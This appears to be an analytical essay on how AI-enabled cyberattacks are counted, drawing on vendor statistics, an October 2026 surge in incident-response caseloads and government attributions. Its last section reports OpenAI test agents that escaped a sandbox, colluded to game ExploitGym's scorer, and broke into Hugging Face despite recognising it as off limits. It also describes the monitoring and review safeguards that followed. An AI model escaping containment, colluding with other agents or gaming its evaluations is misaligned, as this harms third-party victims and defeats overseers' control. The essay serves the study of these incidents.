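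The evidence an attack leaves also depends on what the AI did. Sophos distinguishes three types of attack. In an AI-generated attack, a person uses a model to produce something, such as an email or a script, then deploys it by hand, so the model is no longer involved by the time the victim sees anything. In an AI-augmented attack, a tool calls on a model while it runs, and the victim may be able to see the traffic to an AI service. In an AI-orchestrated attack, the AI acts towards a goal set by a person. According to Otto, Google's investigators found that automated tools are faster but less stealthy and leave noisy traces.

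Investigators therefore probably recognise AI more often in autonomous attacks than in assisted ones, so the list may overstate the autonomous share. In a hypothetical year with 900 assisted and 100 autonomous attacks, investigators who recognised AI in 1% of the assisted attacks and 7% of the autonomous ones would report nine assisted attacks and seven autonomous ones. Autonomous attacks would make up 10% of the attacks but 44% of the reports, which is close to their share of Miessler's list for 2026.

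This bias alone can't explain why the number of attacks in which AI did attack work rose from 13 to 79. Investigators would have had to become about six times better at finding such attacks in a year. They did improve, as the search for open control panels in autumn 2026 shows. But the operators of those panels were also using agents to run more than a thousand attacks, something nobody had documented in 2024.

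Sophos was more cautious about autonomy than one would expect from Miessler's figures. It said that fully autonomous campaigns had not been confirmed at scale, and it called the 2025 espionage campaign "anomalous, rather than illustrative of a trend". Sophos appears to have made that judgement before the attacks on online shops, which make it hard to maintain.

### CrowdStrike's 89%

Security firms could measure the trend better than a list of news reports can, because they also see attacks that never become public. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) gives the best-known figure of this kind, an 89% increase in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" between 2024 and 2025. Miessler's list grew by 196% over the same period.

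As CrowdStrike phrases it, the figure covers attacks by groups that use AI, whether or not they used it in a given attack. A chart in the same report supports this reading. It shows how four groups use AI and gives the percentage increase in incidents for each. One of the increases, 134%, equals the growth in all intrusions by Punk Spider, which is one of the four and was the year's most active ransomware group in CrowdStrike's data. Punk Spider had 198 intrusions in 2025, which implies about 85 in 2024. CrowdStrike knows that the group ran AI-generated scripts in some attacks, but it appears to have counted all of the group's attacks. The withdrawn working paper from MIT's Sloan School made a similar unsupported inference when it attributed ransomware attacks to AI.

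The way CrowdStrike chose the groups could make their attacks appear to increase when they did not. For example, ten groups might each carry out 10 attacks a year. If a firm knows that five of them use AI in the first year and nine in the second, and counts only the known users' attacks each year, its total rises from 50 to 90, or 80%, although no group has become more active. Following the same groups through both years avoids this error, but the firm may still choose groups that were growing anyway. A busy group leaves more evidence, so investigators are more likely to discover that it uses AI. CrowdStrike does not explain in its chapter on AI which method it used.

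That chapter also doesn't give the number of attacks in either year. An 89% rise could mean an increase from 100 attacks to 189 or from 10,000 to 18,900. The most useful comparison would be with groups that don't use AI. If their attacks had risen by 80%, AI would seem to matter little. The 89% rise would be much stronger evidence that AI matters if their attacks had stayed level.

CrowdStrike's February press release (2026) reported the 89% rise, but its headline called attacks by AI-enabled adversaries "AI-enabled attacks", which most readers would take to mean attacks carried out with AI. In August, CyberScoop reported from CrowdStrike's next publication that AI-enabled activity had risen 89% "during the past year". CrowdStrike may have found the same growth in a later period, but it more likely repeated the old figure. If so, a reader who took the two for separate measurements would wrongly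 conclude that growth was holding steady at 89%.

News coverage added AI to another statistic. In its August announcement, CrowdStrike (2026) wrote that when someone had published a demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability, 88% of the exploitation it observed took place within 48 hours. That sentence does not mention AI, but CyberScoop made the broader claim that attackers had used AI to weaponise 88% of vulnerabilities within 48 hours.

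CrowdStrike and Sophos both sell protection against the attacks they count, and CrowdStrike's press release ends with an offer of a free trial. This commercial interest affects the headlines more than the detailed findings. CrowdStrike writes in its report that AI mainly improves established methods, that attackers had not adopted autonomous agents at scale by the end of 2025, and that a Russian group's malware with a built-in call to a language model was no more effective than traditional malware. Sophos likewise found limited evidence of entirely new types of attack. Its view that AI-assisted attacks are more common than anyone can prove also serves its commercial interest, but the case of the agents in the customer's network is good evidence for it.

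### Breakout time

CrowdStrike also publishes a measure of speed. Breakout time is the period between an intruder's first access to a network and the intruder's move from that first machine to another one. Defenders who remove the intruder within that period usually have much less to repair. For criminals, as opposed to state-backed groups, CrowdStrike reports these averages:

| Year | Average breakout time | Change from the year before |
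|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 98 minutes | – |
| 2022 | 84 minutes | −14% |
| 2023 | 62 minutes | −26% |
| 2024 | 48 minutes | −23% |
| 2025 | 29 minutes | −40% |

CrowdStrike describes the latest drop, from 48 to 29 minutes, as a 65% increase in speed, since 48 divided by 29 is about 1.65. The breakout time itself fell by 40%, the largest drop in the series. The fastest breakout of 2025 took 27 seconds.

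The press release links the fall to AI, but the average covers all criminal intrusions, with and without AI. AI also can't be the whole explanation, because the decline was already under way in 2022 and ChatGPT came out only in the last weeks of that year. AI may have contributed to the larger drop in 2025, since a model that suggests the next command could well save an intruder time. But that drop also fits other changes CrowdStrike describes, such as criminals phoning a help desk, getting a password reset and logging in as an employee.

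The average time can change a lot when the mix of attackers changes. CrowdStrike's *Vendor Hype Gives New Meaning to the Term “Zero Trust Security”* (2021), a complaint about exaggeration by rival firms, gives averages for all attackers of just under two hours in 2017, about four and a half in 2018 and nine in 2019. CrowdStrike attributes much of the rise to a rapid increase in criminals, who were less skilled than state-backed groups. Russian state groups took under 19 minutes in 2019.

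Better defence can also shorten the average, because an intruder who never reaches a second machine has no breakout time. CrowdStrike's *First-Ever Adversary Ranking in 2019 Global Threat Report* says its ranking of attackers by speed used only intrusions in which the firm had detected such a move and knew who was responsible. Suppose five intruders need 10, 20, 30, 60 and 120 minutes to break out, an average of 48. If defenders start removing every intruder after 90 minutes, the slowest one drops out of the data and the average falls to 30, although no intruder has become faster.

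CrowdStrike could test AI's contribution by publishing separate averages for intrusions with and without evidence of AI use, along with the number of cases in each group. Intrusions where AI use left no trace would still be counted in the group without AI, which would make the difference between the averages look smaller than it is.

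## The rise in incident-response work in October 2026

In October 2026, many of the firms that investigate intrusions for other companies had more work than they could take on. Their caseloads are more recent than CrowdStrike's yearly figures, which end in 2025, and cover a period after Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out. Most of the firms blame attackers' use of AI, but the caseloads include every kind of incident, and the published figures don't show how many involved AI. Some of the extra work also came from software flaws that researchers, not attackers, had found with AI.

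### The Reuters survey

Guy Segal, chief executive of the Israeli firm Sygnia, told Reuters that the firm turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had between January and June. Reuters surveyed 16 incident-response, technology and insurance firms about October. Most reported large increases, and many put the rise between 30% and 100%, according to Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026), which carries the Reuters article. The article names 17 companies but does not identify the 16 that Reuters surveyed. At least one of the figures, from the cloud security company Wiz, comes from a blog post.

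| Firm | Change | What it counted | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Fivefold | Calls from regular customers for incident responders | Not stated |
| Sygnia | Threefold | Cyberattacks | October 2025 |
| Wiz | Threefold | Requests to investigate suspected breaches | Not stated |
| Cisco | More than double | Incidents | Its 2026 average |
| Kroll | +72% | Incidents | October 2025 |
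| Arctic Wolf, eSentire, Veeam | About +67% each | Incidents or critical cases | October 2025 or another comparable period |
| LevelBlue | +60% | Incidents | October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | +41% (severe incidents level) | Incidents | October 2025 |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | +27% | Incidents | October 2025 |
| Sophos | Flat (billable hours +23%) | Incidents | October 2025 |
| Huntress | Flat | Incidents | October 2025 |
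| SentinelOne | Highest ever | Incidents and requests | The company's whole history |
| Palo Alto Networks, Microsoft, NTT | Up, no figure given | Attacks or incidents | Not stated |

Of the 13 firms that gave a figure for their cases or calls, 11 reported a rise and two, Sophos and Huntress, reported no change. Random fluctuation should have produced some falls too, so the increase is probably real, unless firms with a quiet month chose not to talk. The reports from Sophos and Huntress are especially credible because both companies sell protection and could have profited from reporting a surge.

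Averaging these figures would not give a growth rate for the industry, because the companies counted different things and compared different periods. GuidePoint and Wiz counted requests for help, some of which will be false alarms, while Rapid7 counted incidents. In *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026), GuidePoint's Justin Timothy describes ransomware gangs returning from a summer lull. A comparison with the 2026 average, like Cisco's, therefore includes a seasonal rise that a comparison with the previous October would leave out.

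The firms also gave percentages without case counts. If a small firm goes from 10 cases to 30 and a large one stays at 1,000, the average of their growth rates is 100%, but their combined caseload grows by only about 2%.

Seven firms clearly compared October 2026 with October 2025. Their results range from no change to a tripling at Sygnia, with Rapid7's 41% increase in the middle. Some press coverage made the increase sound larger. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, wrote that security firms "say data breaches have doubled since last year", but of the seven, only Sygnia reported at least a doubling.

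### Evidence that AI was responsible

The timing fits the firms' explanation. Free programs that coordinate hacking agents were spreading by autumn, and one hacker used such a program against more than 1,200 websites from late September. Britain's NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, and Martin quotes its statement that organisations "across multiple sectors" were reporting incidents caused by these programs. Of these, Artex attracted the most attention. It is an open-source program that uses a language model to run attacks largely on its own. Markovic (2026) reports in *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* that Microsoft has found hackers linked to China and North Korea using it.

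Rapid7's results are also roughly consistent with attackers using agents to try familiar weaknesses on many poorly protected systems. Its total incidents rose 41%, but the number of severe incidents stayed level. If 20% of incidents had been severe in October 2025, for example, about 14% would have been severe a year later. Christiaan Beek, a vice president at the firm, said lower-level intrusions were spiking, but was wary of the idea that hackers with AI were overwhelming defenders. Beek also called the increase part of "a year-long climb in volume", which suggests gradual growth more than a sudden jump in October.

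Harm may therefore have grown much less than the number of incidents. October's severe incidents are an incomplete measure of that harm, because an intruder who gets in during October may not deploy ransomware until December.

Sophos had as many incidents as a year earlier but billed 23% more hours, so each one took about 23% more hours on average. Troy Bettencourt, who leads the incident-response practice at Palo Alto Networks, told Axios that investigations one consultant could once handle now need teams of five to 20. A few such cases can overload a firm. If a firm has 100 cases that each need one person, and five of them start to need ten people each, it needs 145 people instead of 100. AI might be the reason, if agents reach more machines and leave more records to examine, but an investigation can also grow because a nervous client wants more systems checked. Either way, exhausted staff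 and clients being turned away don't prove that attacks have become more frequent.

Segal told Reuters that criminals also seemed to be struggling with the volume. An American company agreed to a ransomware gang's demands, but when it tried to pay, the gang replied that it was "too busy currently" and would return when it had capacity. This could happen if agents broke into companies faster than people could negotiate with the victims. But this is one anecdote, and the gang could have been busy for other reasons.

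### Software flaws that defenders found with AI

AI can create work for incident responders even when no attacker uses it. In October, researchers used AI to find vulnerabilities that had long gone unnoticed in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of websites. As a result, European governments took some sites offline on 21 October.

Many companies then wanted to know whether they were at risk. Samantha Lewis, head of threat intelligence at the security firm Armadin, described a flood of requests from customers. Her team spent days sorting through hundreds of supposed exploits, many of which did not work. Palo Alto Networks moved staff from other projects into incident response to prepare for attacks through the PHP flaws. The security chief at the software company Ivanti lost sleep that week, even though the company had little exposure.

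This kind of work, such as answering a customer who asks whether its website is vulnerable, could raise a count of requests but should not raise a count of confirmed intrusions. In the survey, the fivefold increase at GuidePoint and the threefold increase at Wiz are both increases in requests.

Once the flaws were public, attackers could also use them to break into systems. If a person exploited one by hand, the attack would not be AI-assisted, though it might never have happened if AI had not found the flaw. Counting it as AI-enabled hacking would confuse using AI to find flaws with using it to carry out attacks.

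The PHP flaws were among a much larger number of vulnerabilities discovered at the time. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand in October. The British government also tested AI on its own networks and found hundreds of possible security problems, some critical.

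When the NCSC published these findings on 3 November, experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the agency announced the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. The two statements are consistent because the NCSC said those attacks used no new weaknesses. So the new discoveries had probably led to more patching and checking than break-ins by then, at least as far as the NCSC could see.

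The PHP flaws also became public too late to explain all of October's rise. For a firm that normally gets one case a day, a 60% rise over the month would mean about 19 extra cases. If the PHP flaws caused all of them, the firm would have received nearly three times its usual number of cases in the last 11 days. That is possible for one firm, but Bettencourt said on 30 October that demand had been climbing for six weeks, or since mid-September. Weekly counts would show how much of the rise came before 21 October.

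### Overflow, new clients and old intrusions

A firm's caseload depends on several things besides the number of intrusions. Leaving out false alarms, one can write it as

caseload = intrusions × share discovered × share of victims who hire help × firm's share of that work

If each of the four rises by 15%, the caseload rises by 75%, although there are only 15% more intrusions.

The firm's share of the work can change quickly when competitors are full. Sygnia was turning victims away, and Bettencourt said that even Palo Alto's subcontractors had no capacity left. The rejected victims presumably called other firms. If each firm has a probability *p* of being full, and victims keep calling until one accepts, each victim makes 1/(1 − *p*) calls on average, which is two calls when half the firms are full and five when 80% are. Requests across the industry could therefore increase fivefold even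 if the number of victims stayed the same.

Overflow is a less convincing explanation for GuidePoint's fivefold rise, because those calls came from regular customers, who would normally try GuidePoint first. Overflow can move cases to firms that still have room, but it can't inflate the total number of accepted cases if each victim ends up with one firm. A firm that is already full cannot accept more cases, so its caseload understates the demand for its help.

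A security firm's incident count can also rise because the firm has gained customers, and a takeover can add many at once. A firm with 1,000 customers and 50 incidents in one October might have 1,400 customers and 70 incidents in the next. Its count would be up 40%, but the rate would still be five incidents per 100 customers. The published survey results don't include customer numbers, so readers can't calculate this rate for the firms in the table.

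Another complication is dwell time, the time between a break-in and its discovery. Responders get a case only after somebody notices the intrusion, which may be months after it began. Suppose, for illustration, that intruders break into ten companies a month and stay hidden for three months on average. Companies then discover ten intrusions a month, and about 30 are undiscovered at any time. If a scare prompts every company to search its systems, responders could receive 40 cases in one month even though break-ins had not increased.

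Something like this happened on a small scale in Canada, where the government found a breach of one system after noticing suspicious activity elsewhere in its networks. Such discoveries should add fewer cases over time, because companies can discover a backlog of old intrusions only once. A lasting rise in caseloads would therefore point to more attacks. In an article published on 30 November, Reuters quoted Lee Klarich of Palo Alto Networks as saying that the work was "not really ebbing", but the survey contains no full counts for November.

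Caseloads also leave out many victims. Few small shops would hire a specialist firm after a hacking agent broke in, and many may never notice the intrusion. A campaign with a hundred small victims could therefore add less to these figures than one difficult investigation at a bank.

### Which events officials attributed to AI

The events of "Black October" were connected to AI in different ways. Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, groups a decade-old PHP flaw with "AI agents going off script". Neither is an AI-assisted attack, because researchers found the PHP vulnerabilities and no criminal directs agents that exceed their permissions. Reuters mentions the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance when describing a series of breaches attributed to AI tools.

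The table compares that theft with three attacks on governments that autumn.

| Target | When it came to light | Statement about AI | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 22 October | "An AI generated cyber campaign" | Reports that EU investigators detected Artex |
| Binance | 29 October | Binance reported misuse of its own internal AI tool | Binance's account of the intrusion |
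| Canadian government | Several weeks up to 30 November | Activity "appears" to involve AI-enabled tools | None |
| UK Department for Work and Pensions | 26 November | AI tools enabled the attack | The attack's "speed and nature" |

The British attack and the discovery of the Canadian breach came in late November, so they can't explain October's caseloads, but they show how governments decide that an attack involved AI.

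The cyberattack on the British government disabled online welfare and pension services. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the speed and nature of the activity indicated AI tools. Later in the same answer, he said that "we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack". Downing Street used the weaker word "suggested". The government has not said which agency made the assessment, or whether AI helped human hackers or ran the attack itself.

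KBY Technologies' *DWP and Canada AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks* points out that the department's own notice, last updated on 29 November, did not mention AI. The responsible minister, Pat McFadden, also declined to promise a full account, arguing that too much detail could help future attackers. His concern is reasonable, and the investigators may have better evidence than they can publish. But speed alone is weak evidence of AI use, because ordinary automated programs are fast too. On Miessler's scale, an inference from what the attackers left behind would count as "strong", but someone who read only Burnham's second sentence might grade the case as "confirmed".

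Canada's government was more cautious, saying on 30 November that unauthorised activity in its networks over several weeks appeared to involve AI-enabled tools. The foreign ministry had discovered on 25 November that someone had breached its online system for export permits. ABC News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack, warns some services may go offline* (2026) notes that officials did not identify the attackers or link the activity to the European or British attacks. The government added that AI helps attackers find and use known vulnerabilities more quickly, but this describes the threat in general and does not show how this intruder worked.

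The case involving the European Commission seems better supported. Markovic writes that CERT-EU, the security team for EU institutions, reportedly detected attackers using Artex in the campaign. This would be much stronger evidence of AI use than speed, because Artex relies on a language model and a particular program can leave traces that investigators recognise. But KBY Technologies, citing The Register, reports that none of the three governments had said which AI tools the attackers used, so the link to Artex rests on press reports rather than a public finding.

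Markovic also mentions that FinCEN, an American agency that tracks financial crime, took some systems offline that autumn after unauthorised access, but does not report any official finding that the intruder used AI. An analyst who counted every intrusion in the article as an AI attack would have included this one.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, more than four times the $1.5 billion taken from another exchange, Bybit, in 2025. The FBI attributed both thefts to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group. *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* (Radcliffe) reports that the bureau investigated with the Secret Service and the US tax authority's criminal investigators. North Korea denies responsibility. Condon's account of the FBI's findings, in *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack*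 (2026), describes how the thieves were converting the money and does not mention AI.

Binance's own report does mention AI. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes an intrusion that began in June, when an engineer downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's passwords, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were. In September, they approached a second engineer about a job at an invented company. After several interviews, they persuaded the engineer to download a coding test that contained malware.

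On 20 October, the attackers used that engineer's computer and an AI tool belonging to Binance to take control of two other developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to start emptying the exchange's wallets.

This was an AI-assisted attack under a loose definition, because the intruders used an AI tool for one step. But it is unclear from the public account whether the tool helped them hack or just had access to systems they wanted, and there is no sign in it that they brought a powerful model of their own. Attackers could have used fake job offers and stolen passwords in the same theft years earlier. Security experts have warned that North Korean groups may be using AI for such thefts. The warning is plausible, but it isn't based on evidence from this theft.

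The theft also shows why financial losses are a poor measure of a monthly trend. Binance would add one case to a responder's October count, although the intrusion started in June. The same theft would make October look like a global turning point in a chart of money stolen. The size of the loss also depends on whether it is measured before or after recovery, since about $2.85 billion of the assets had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November.

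### October compared with longer series

The 2026 edition of Verizon's yearly breach study covers only the year to October 2025, but it shows how fast incidents were growing before October 2026. Mengesha and colleagues noted that incidents rose about 40% in that year and confirmed breaches about 80%. Among the seven firms that compared October 2026 with October 2025, the median increase in caseload was 41%. By this rough comparison, caseloads grew about as fast as Verizon's incidents had a year earlier, which is no sign of acceleration in the second sense, a rising growth rate.

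The comparison is rough, partly because the organisations that supply Verizon's cases can change from year to year. It also gives little information about how sudden the rise was. If breaches grew steadily at Verizon's rate of 80% a year, or about 5% a month, October's figure would be about a quarter higher than the average for the previous nine months. Cisco's incident count in October was more than twice its 2026 average. Seasonal changes may account for some of that increase, but steady growth at Verizon's rate would be too slow to produce it.

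October 2026 should be the last month of Verizon's next reporting year, but even a very bad month can have little effect on a yearly total. If 11 months have 100 breaches each and the twelfth has 160, the total is only 5% higher than if every month had 100. Verizon would have to publish monthly counts for the October rise to stand out. Even monthly counts could not establish the cause, because Verizon's breach records do not show whether the attackers used AI.

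Official surveys of potential victims avoid some of the problems with caseloads. The UK government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey asks a sample of businesses and charities whether they noticed a breach or attack in the previous 12 months. The sample includes organisations that never hired an incident responder and those that noticed nothing, so the survey can estimate the share that noticed a breach or attack. The result doesn't depend on how many cases an incident-response firm can take or who its customers are.

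But the survey's best-known result, the share of organisations with at least one breach or attack, is not suited to measuring a surge. A company that noticed one attack in the first year and ten in the second counts once in each year. The survey also counts deceptive emails as attacks, and phishing dominates the result, so a large rise in intrusions could have little effect on it. Organisations can also report only what they noticed, so the survey can't reliably count attacks that used AI.

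The October figures are therefore reasonable evidence that incident responders had more work than a year earlier, and that many had more cases. But they give only one growth rate for each firm, so they can't show whether growth sped up. Rapid7's 41% growth would be a speed-up if its caseload had grown by 20% in the year to October 2025, and a slowdown if it had grown by 60%.

Measuring acceleration in the third sense, a rising share of attacks that involve AI, would require the firms to record in each case whether they found signs of AI use. Without those records, a firm whose caseload doubled could not tell whether AI's share had risen.

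## The intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's test models

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, investigated an intrusion by AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability. The agents were looking for ways to pass the test, and nobody had intended the intrusion. Hugging Face disclosed it five days before OpenAI publicly acknowledged its part, and for most of those five days neither company knew whose agents they were.

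### The test and the intrusion

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks based on real vulnerabilities in widely used software. In each task, a model must turn a vulnerability into a working attack and retrieve a secret code as proof. In the May paper that introduced the test, Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 120 and GPT-5.4 solved 54 (quoted in Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*).

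OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the safeguards that normally block such work. It ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the agents off the internet. The agents escaped and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into part of Hugging Face's live systems. OpenAI's technical report says the agents ran their own code on 41 servers, took full control of at least one, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and datasets.

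METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, investigated the agents' behaviour using about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents that should have worked separately helped one another cheat on the test, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and roughly 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

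The agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Within four hours, they had found a way to work out the secret codes without doing the tasks, but some had read the ExploitGym paper and wrongly concluded that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found the code. The break-in therefore did not improve the agents' scores.

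Some agents saw what the others were doing, reasoned that it was unethical and refused to take part. Others recognised that Hugging Face was probably off limits and attacked it anyway. One held back until another agent told it to go ahead, which it treated as authorisation.

### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts give the following sequence.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people made of it |
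|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw unauthorised communication between agents and unauthorised internet access | The leaders of the July security response did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about activity in OpenAI's research network | On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal service | Staff repaired it, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
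| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days, but OpenAI did not |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | It knew that AI agents were responsible, but not which model they used or who ran them |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face | It was asking, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity in its own systems | Nobody yet saw a connection with Hugging Face |
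| 20 July | The two companies compared evidence | OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role | The attack now had a known source |

OpenAI recognised its role nine days after the break-in began and about eight weeks after its staff first saw agents getting onto the internet. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was true of the activity in OpenAI's own network, but the alert came three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack.

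That alert was also partly luck, because it concerned agents that were still attacking OpenAI's own systems. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have had no reason to look. Hugging Face might still have traced the attack, since its investigation found the name of an OpenAI system. A small company with less expertise might have found the damage but never learned who caused it.

Hugging Face first tried to investigate the intrusion by analysing a log of more than 17,000 events with commercial AI models, but they refused to process the attackers' commands because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from a criminal. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days. Willison considers this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure.

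On 28 July, OpenAI reported that the agents had also used accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other tests. The technical report, published on 26 August, describes how an agent took control of an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. Modal said the agent had not compromised its platform. OpenAI was also a victim, since the agents could read 956 secrets stored in its internal systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

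OpenAI had records of what its agents did in July, but its systems for monitoring their reasoning were not running on these tests. The people who saw warning signs did not connect them. A count of attacks based on victims' reports would have included this one from 16 July but misidentified the kind of culprit, while one based on AI companies' disclosures would have missed it until 21 July.

### How to count it

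On 20 July, the incident looked like a crime. Hugging Face had reported it to law enforcement and did not know whether the attacker was using an open-weight model or a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called it one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack and described a shift from AI-assisted to AI-led hacking. Someone tracking autonomous attacks could reasonably have counted it that day.

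A day later, it was clear that no criminal was involved. The case now counted as an unauthorised model action, although the evidence in Hugging Face's systems had not changed. OpenAI had instructed the agents to hack, but only inside the test, and nobody had chosen Hugging Face as a target.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), from an industry body, calls the intrusion the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack. That fairly describes how the agents behaved, since they worked without human direction. But including the case in a series meant to show what criminals and spies are doing would add an attack that no criminal or spy carried out. Google's description of a November case as the first fully automated AI cyberattack is easier to understand if Google, too, counts accidents separately.

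The intrusion should still be included in studies of harm to victims, though not in studies of how many people use AI to attack. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace credentials, and it hired outside specialists. It also lost control of private data, some of which GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied into a public dataset, so the intrusion probably meets even Verizon's strict definition of a breach.

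An analyst must also choose what to count. The incident involved 700 attacking agents, 41 servers at Hugging Face and accounts on several other services, but it came from one company's tests over a few days. Under Miessler's rule of one entry per operation, it would count as a single case. Counting agents would produce an enormous jump in July, which would reflect how many copies OpenAI was running more than how often such events happen.

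The rule does not help when an attack's origin is unknown. Some of the unexplained agent attacks in public lists could be accidents. There is no evidence that this is common, but before July few investigators would have considered it. OpenAI's disclosure gave other companies a reason to look, and within weeks Anthropic and Meta also said that their models had hacked real systems during testing.

### Why OpenAI expects its products to behave differently

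OpenAI argues that the test conditions were very different from those in its products. Customers' requests pass through filters that should block tasks like those in ExploitGym. The products also give the model standing instructions to stay within bounds, and in OpenAI's coding tool a second model can review risky steps before the first one takes them.

OpenAI tested these differences after the incident. With the instructions and software used in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also ran the reviewing model on a set of transcripts from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript.

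The agents also faced unusual pressure. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Agents were more likely to join the unauthorised cooperation when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning, and it allowed some far more than any customer can buy.

These are good reasons not to apply July's rate of misbehaviour to ordinary customers. But the hundredfold figure comes from preliminary experiments by OpenAI, and customers start far more runs than testers do, so even a low rate could produce many attacks. Suppose one test run in a hundred led to an attack and product runs were a hundred times safer. A million product runs would still lead to 100 attacks. This example is hypothetical, and few customers set a model impossible hacking tasks.

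OpenAI has since begun monitoring the models' written reasoning, which it says would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, since agents often described openly what they were doing. However, an alert reached staff on 27 June, and they let the test continue. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff should respond to the most serious alerts by pausing the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

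Outside researchers have not confirmed these claims about safeguards. METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI, but their agreement limited them to studying the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It excluded how well the safeguards worked, how much damage was done and how good OpenAI's own investigation was. Nearly all their data came from 7 to 13 July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR called for outsiders to examine the causes of such events.

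Even if OpenAI is right about its customers, a criminal running agents on an open-weight model without safeguards would be operating under conditions closer to those of the July test. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open ones, will soon have comparable abilities and that attackers will deliberately use groups of agents.

### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI shut down the research model in late July. On 18 August, it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

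OpenAI attributed the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. Astra was not involved in the attack. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The article also reports that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety concerns. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

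In late August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into the incident, and other states asked the company to preserve documents.

The second pause followed another containment failure on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case, the argument that the run was safe, had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said the pause would last until it had verified the fix and tested the system further.

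This time, OpenAI itself disclosed the event within about a week. By November, it was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Wider monitoring should by itself reveal more such events.

### Growing capability or weak containment

The attack is good evidence of the agents' capability because they found previously unknown weaknesses in real systems and gained control of servers at a company with its own security team. OpenAI concluded in July that success on the UK AI Security Institute's ranges did carry over to real networks, which sceptics could have doubted because the ranges had no human defenders.

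But the agents had help from login details that people had accidentally exposed online, and they pooled the work of hundreds of runs. OpenAI reports many failed attacks without saying how many, so nobody outside the company can calculate a success rate like the one Fagerland calculated for the online shops. Hugging Face caught the agents within days, which fits Irregular's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol was much better at breaking in than at avoiding detection.

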